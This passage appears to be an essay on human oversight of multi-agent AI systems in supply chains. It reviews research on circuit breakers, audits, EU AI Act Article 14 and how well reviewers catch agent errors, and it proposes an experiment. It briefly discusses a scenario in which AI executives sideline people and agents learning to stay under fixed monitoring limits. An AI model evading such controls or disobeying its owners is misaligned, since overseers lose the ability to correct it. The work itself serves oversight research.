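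Some AI safety researchers replied that the software in the story fails to do what its owners want. They argued that an AI chief executive that served its shareholders would warn the board, and that the shareholders would spend some of their enormous wealth on food and water to stay alive. Critch answered that a board may tell the software to stop consulting it, because meetings slow the company down. He said every board would prefer all companies to slow down, but none can arrange it. His critics suggested that capable, obedient software could negotiate such an agreement for them.

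The critics seem right about the ending, which requires either disobedient software or a failure to agree that continues while people are dying. The early steps are more believable because they need only ordinary competition. Most planning managers still want people to make the decisions, but they might change their minds if a rival that required no human approvals delivered a day sooner. The story gives no probabilities. It is useful here mainly because it shows how people can lose their understanding of a system by choosing speed over reports, even when better reports are possible.

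### Rules for a market of agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider a similar future, but concentrate on preventing harm. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a single system that can do any task people routinely do. Tomašev and colleagues argue that AGI might first appear as a "patchwork" of narrower agents. One agent might follow news about ports, another forecast sales and a third negotiate with suppliers. Together they could run a purchasing department, though none could alone. Companies have a reason to build such groups, because a cheap specialist is often good enough. A group could become dangerously capable without anyone noticing, since developers mostly test one system at a time.

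"Distributional AGI Safety" proposes four layers of protection: rules for the market in which agents trade, minimum standards for each agent, monitoring, and law. Many of the market rules would work even if nobody could explain an agent's reasoning. Each agent would have an identity linked to a legal owner, and a tamper-proof record would list its transactions. An agent that filled a shared database with redundant data would pay a fee. Before a risky task, an agent would put down a deposit, which it would lose if it caused harm through malice or negligence.

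Tomašev and colleagues also propose circuit breakers, which slow or stop trading when activity looks dangerous. If a supplier normally receives 200 orders an hour, a breaker that trips at 600 would interrupt a surge of repeated orders before anyone had found the cause. But agents may learn to stay just below a fixed limit, so the researchers recommend changing limits that are hidden from the agents. If planners don't know the limits either, they can't predict when trading will stop, which makes the system harder to understand.

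Tomašev and colleagues expect that people will need to approve consequential actions but that the number of actions could overwhelm them. Most of the measures they propose still need development, and using several layers of protection helps much only if the layers tend to fail for different reasons. They nevertheless suggest that a group of agents may be easier to govern than one powerful system, because outsiders can observe transactions more easily than thoughts. This is plausible for agents that trade on a platform with complete records, but less so for agents that affect each other through a shared model or stock record without transacting.

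### Whether anyone needs to understand the whole

Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that an economy can work well even though nobody understands all of it. In his example, the price of tin rises because a mine closes or someone finds a new use for the metal, and manufacturers use less without needing to know which happened. No planner could collect all the local knowledge behind their decisions, but each manufacturer can get the part they need from the price. Tomašev and colleagues also appeal to dispersed knowledge when they predict many specialised agents instead of one large one.

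Hayek's argument is strong against the idea that somebody must track every order, but it is weaker for the failures in supply chains and databases, because many of them involve signals other than prices. In the bullwhip models, each firm responds sensibly to the orders it receives, yet the factory still gets orders far out of line with what customers are buying. A supplier could raise its price during a surge to discourage exaggerated orders, but price changes also help cause the bullwhip effect. And when one agent makes another's stock reading out of date, neither pays for the damage.

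Hayek's markets also rely on rules, such as property and contract, that somebody has to design and enforce. Designing the equivalent rules for automated systems, such as load limits, requires some understanding of collective effects. In the model of an overloaded service, an engineer could calculate the safe load only by knowing both the server's capacity and the clients' tendency to send a request twice.

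Liability is another example. Suppose one company's agent passes a job to a second company's agent, which calls a third, and together they cause a loss. Srinivasan, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, points out that a court can't divide the blame without a record of what passed between the agents. Since January 2026, a California law has stopped those who develop, modify or use an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously, but the law doesn't divide responsibility among several companies. Srinivasan suggests that legislators could presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless that developer proves otherwise. This would reduce the need to explain how the loss happened. But if the presumption were wrong and nobody could disprove it, the company best placed to prevent the next loss would have little reason to act.

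People can sometimes correct a mistake without understanding it. Railway's customers have 48 hours to undo a deletion before it becomes final, and a planner can cancel a surplus order of shampoo. But the duplicate orders will continue until someone finds out that both agents relied on the same reading.

Zhu and colleagues take a position between these views. They think no individual has to understand everything, but people who are accountable for a system need an understanding suited to their responsibility, along with evidence, authority and a chance to respond. Without enough control, such a person may be blamed for a failure they could not have prevented. Zhu and colleagues add that ignorance doesn't necessarily excuse an organisation that had a duty to find out. For the two ordering agents, this would mean that nobody has to track every order, but somebody has to be responsible for how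 the agents share the stock record and be able to change that arrangement.

### Oversight across several companies

This responsibility is hardest to assign when the agents belong to different companies. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, distinguish three situations:

- One organisation governs every agent. A retailer that runs both ordering agents can stop them, read their logs and change their rules.
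- Several organisations share an environment and agree on its rules. A retailer and its suppliers might use a common ordering platform, where each can stop only its own agents.
- Agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority, as when a purchasing agent buys from unknown sellers on the internet.

The further a company moves down this list, the more its safety depends on agreements and infrastructure it doesn't control. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that agents from different organisations may never have been tested together, and that each organisation knows little about the others' designs. Reid and colleagues advise companies to identify their situation before they deploy an agent, and to recognise where their own controls end. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, which draws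 on a 2026 workshop, finds that current governance frameworks are not equipped for the risks that arise when different organisations' agents interact.

Ordinary audits may miss these risks. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, observe that auditors mostly test either an AI model by itself or a finished product from the outside. In their hypothetical example, an employee tells a company's support chatbot about feeling overwhelmed. A database adds recent messages about late nights, an outside service classifies the case as a crisis, and a language model writes a crisis response. The employee's momentary stress leads to a formal report, although no single component has obviously failed.

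Suppose a weather service, a forecasting model, an ordering agent and a supplier's agent each add 20% to the figure they pass on, as a precaution. The final order would be 1.2⁴, or about 2.07, times what the shop needs. An auditor who accepts a margin of 20% would approve every component. An auditor who tests only the finished system would see the doubled order but not where it came from. Publishing the details of one model doesn't solve this, because the other components may remain secret. Neumann and Singh make a convincing case that such audits can miss cascades, but they don't measure how often this happens.

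Bohr (2026), in *Coordination transparency*, proposes four tools for directly overseeing the interactions between agents. In the shampoo example, an interaction log would record which stock reading each order relied on. Live monitoring would flag two orders that relied on the same reading, and an "intervention hook" would let someone pause the second. A boundary condition would forbid any order that took the expected stock above 100.

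Database engineers have long used similar tools, so a company could apply them to its own agents fairly easily. Using them across several companies would require the companies to agree on who may read the logs and who may pause an order. A supplier might refuse to share an agent's reasoning because doing so would reveal costs or other customers. It could instead share only the time and version of the data behind each order, which would reveal much less but is enough to detect outdated readings.

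### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, stop the system, and remain aware that people tend to rely on machines too much. These requirements cover much of what overseers need to notice problems, explain them and intervene, but do not require them to predict each output.

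Most systems in supply chains and databases fall outside the article, because the Act doesn't list ordering goods or tuning a database as a high-risk use. It does list AI that assigns tasks to workers based on their behaviour or personal traits, or monitors their performance, which could include some warehouse software. It also lists AI used as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. AI that protects a data centre from a dangerous failure might qualify, but an agent that only makes queries faster probably wouldn't. Safety components of some regulated products, such as certain machinery, are also high-risk. Amazon's DNS programs followed rules written by people, so they probably wouldn't count as AI.

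The article is also about individual AI systems, so two systems could each have a stop button and a trained overseer and still place duplicate orders. Srinivasan notes that the Act gives duties to the provider that develops a system and the deployer that uses it, which leaves gaps when one company's agent calls another's at runtime.

The high-risk rules, including Article 14, don't bind anyone yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for regulated products. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

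### Whether reviewers catch errors

Laws like this rely on people being able to oversee algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies and concluded that people generally can't provide the oversight they require. He also argued that such policies can make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable because an official appears to be checking it. He proposed that agencies be required to justify using an algorithm, and show evidence that their form of oversight works, before they adopt it.

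Earlier experiments support his concern. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes one by Green and Chen (2019), who gave people pretrial case files with or without an algorithm's risk score. In some conditions, the score widened the racial disparity in their decisions. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro et al., 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination outperformed both when the people alone were more accurate than the AI, so the result is no reason to remove experts who are more accurate than the software.

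Newer studies test people who oversee agents. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 12 people each. In the first, employees of a large technology company supervised an agent that used a web browser to do three jobs at once. One job was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 completed attempts were wrong. In another job, a participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items added to a food order, but the basket contained only two.

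Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, but their accuracy hardly improved. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than they were without the display. In the studies, people often defended a wrong answer by saying that the agent had followed a reasonable process. The experiment had 12 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate gain in accuracy. The rise in misplaced confidence is still a good reason to measure more than speed and satisfaction.

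*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most research on oversight either uses short, artificial tasks like these or is purely conceptual, and that researchers are only beginning to study what overseers do at work. Meanwhile, companies are already deploying agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied mainly on people to evaluate them.

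Small differences in software can greatly change how much people have to check. In another study it cites, two systems differed in accuracy by 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone, but to reach 76% reliability, people had to review 29.6% of one system's cases and 39.2% of the other's. A retailer that orders a million combinations of product and warehouse once a week places about 143,000 orders a day. At one minute per order, reviewing those shares would take about 88 and 117 full-time reviewers.

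Reviewers can catch only the errors that reach them, as *Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out in a study of AI in public services. If a company sends a planner only the shampoo orders above 100 bottles, the two orders for 60 go through unchecked. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds that oversight depends on whether errors are detectable, whether overseers can identify them and whether the available interventions work. Suppose 40% of faulty orders reach a reviewer, who spots 60% of those and stops 80% of the ones spotted in time. The review then prevents 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 19%, of faulty orders. Training the reviewer to spot every faulty order they receive would raise this only to 32%.

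A company can measure most aspects of its human review itself. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends planting known faults and recording how many of them reviewers catch. It also suggests comparing how often people overrule the machine with how often the machine is wrong. Someone who never overrules a program known to make errors is not really reviewing it. Such figures would make Amazon's mandatory approvals, for example, much more informative.

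### A study of overseers

None of this evidence shows which reports would help people understand a group of ordering agents. Researchers could find out with a simulated supply chain of four firms, like those in the beer game experiments. Working planners would oversee the whole chain, and the researchers would randomly give each of them one of four reports:

- a plain report with every firm's stock, orders and deliveries
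- the plain report and each agent's stated reasons
- the plain report and a log of the data behind each order, including repeated requests
- a layered summary, with all of these details on request.

Everyone would have the same amount of time. In some runs, the researchers would plant a fault, such as a duplicate order based on an outdated reading, an agent that ignores goods on order, or repeated requests that overload the stock database. Other runs would have no fault, but some of these would include a real rise in demand, which an overseer might mistake for a fault.

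The researchers would save the complete state of the chain at certain moments and rerun it from there 200 times. Since AI agents behave differently in each run, this would show what was likely to happen as well as what did happen.

| Test of understanding | Task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that something is wrong | Raise an alarm | Faults caught, and false alarms in runs without a fault |
| Explain a past event | Name the cause and the steps that followed | Agreement with the planted fault |
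| Predict behaviour | Estimate the chance that the factory runs out within four weeks | Distance from the share of reruns in which it does |
| Choose an intervention that works | Pick one change to the chain | Average cost saved across the reruns |

If the factory ran out in 120 of the 200 reruns, the correct prediction would be 60%, and a person who answered 80% would be off by 20 percentage points. In the second test, graders would not know which report each person had seen.

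Participants would also rate their confidence, so the researchers could see whether a report made people surer without making them more accurate. Participants would write down their own judgement before seeing any automated diagnosis. In a final run, everyone would get only the plain report, which would show whether they had learned something about the supply chain or had depended on the extra information each time.

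The researchers would need about 90 people per report, or 360 altogether, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 70% in the share who choose the right repair, with one choice per person. Twelve per report would be too few. Recruiting 360 people is feasible, since the repeat of Croson and Donohue's experiment had 484 participants, although planners are harder to recruit than students.

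The study could also inform the dispute over Hayek. Half of each group could oversee a chain with a fixed limit on orders, though this would require recruiting more people. If the limit kept costs low whichever report people saw, and whether or not they could explain the faults, understanding would matter less than good rules, at least for these faults. If people needed the log to choose a repair that worked, the limit would not be a substitute for understanding. To test collective understanding across companies, a later version could put one person in charge of each firm and let only half of the teams share their logs.

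Overseers would probably perform better in an experiment that lasts an afternoon than they would at work, because they would know to expect faults. At work, weeks may pass without one. A company could correct for this by running the simulated chain alongside planners' normal duties for two months and planting a single fault without telling them when.
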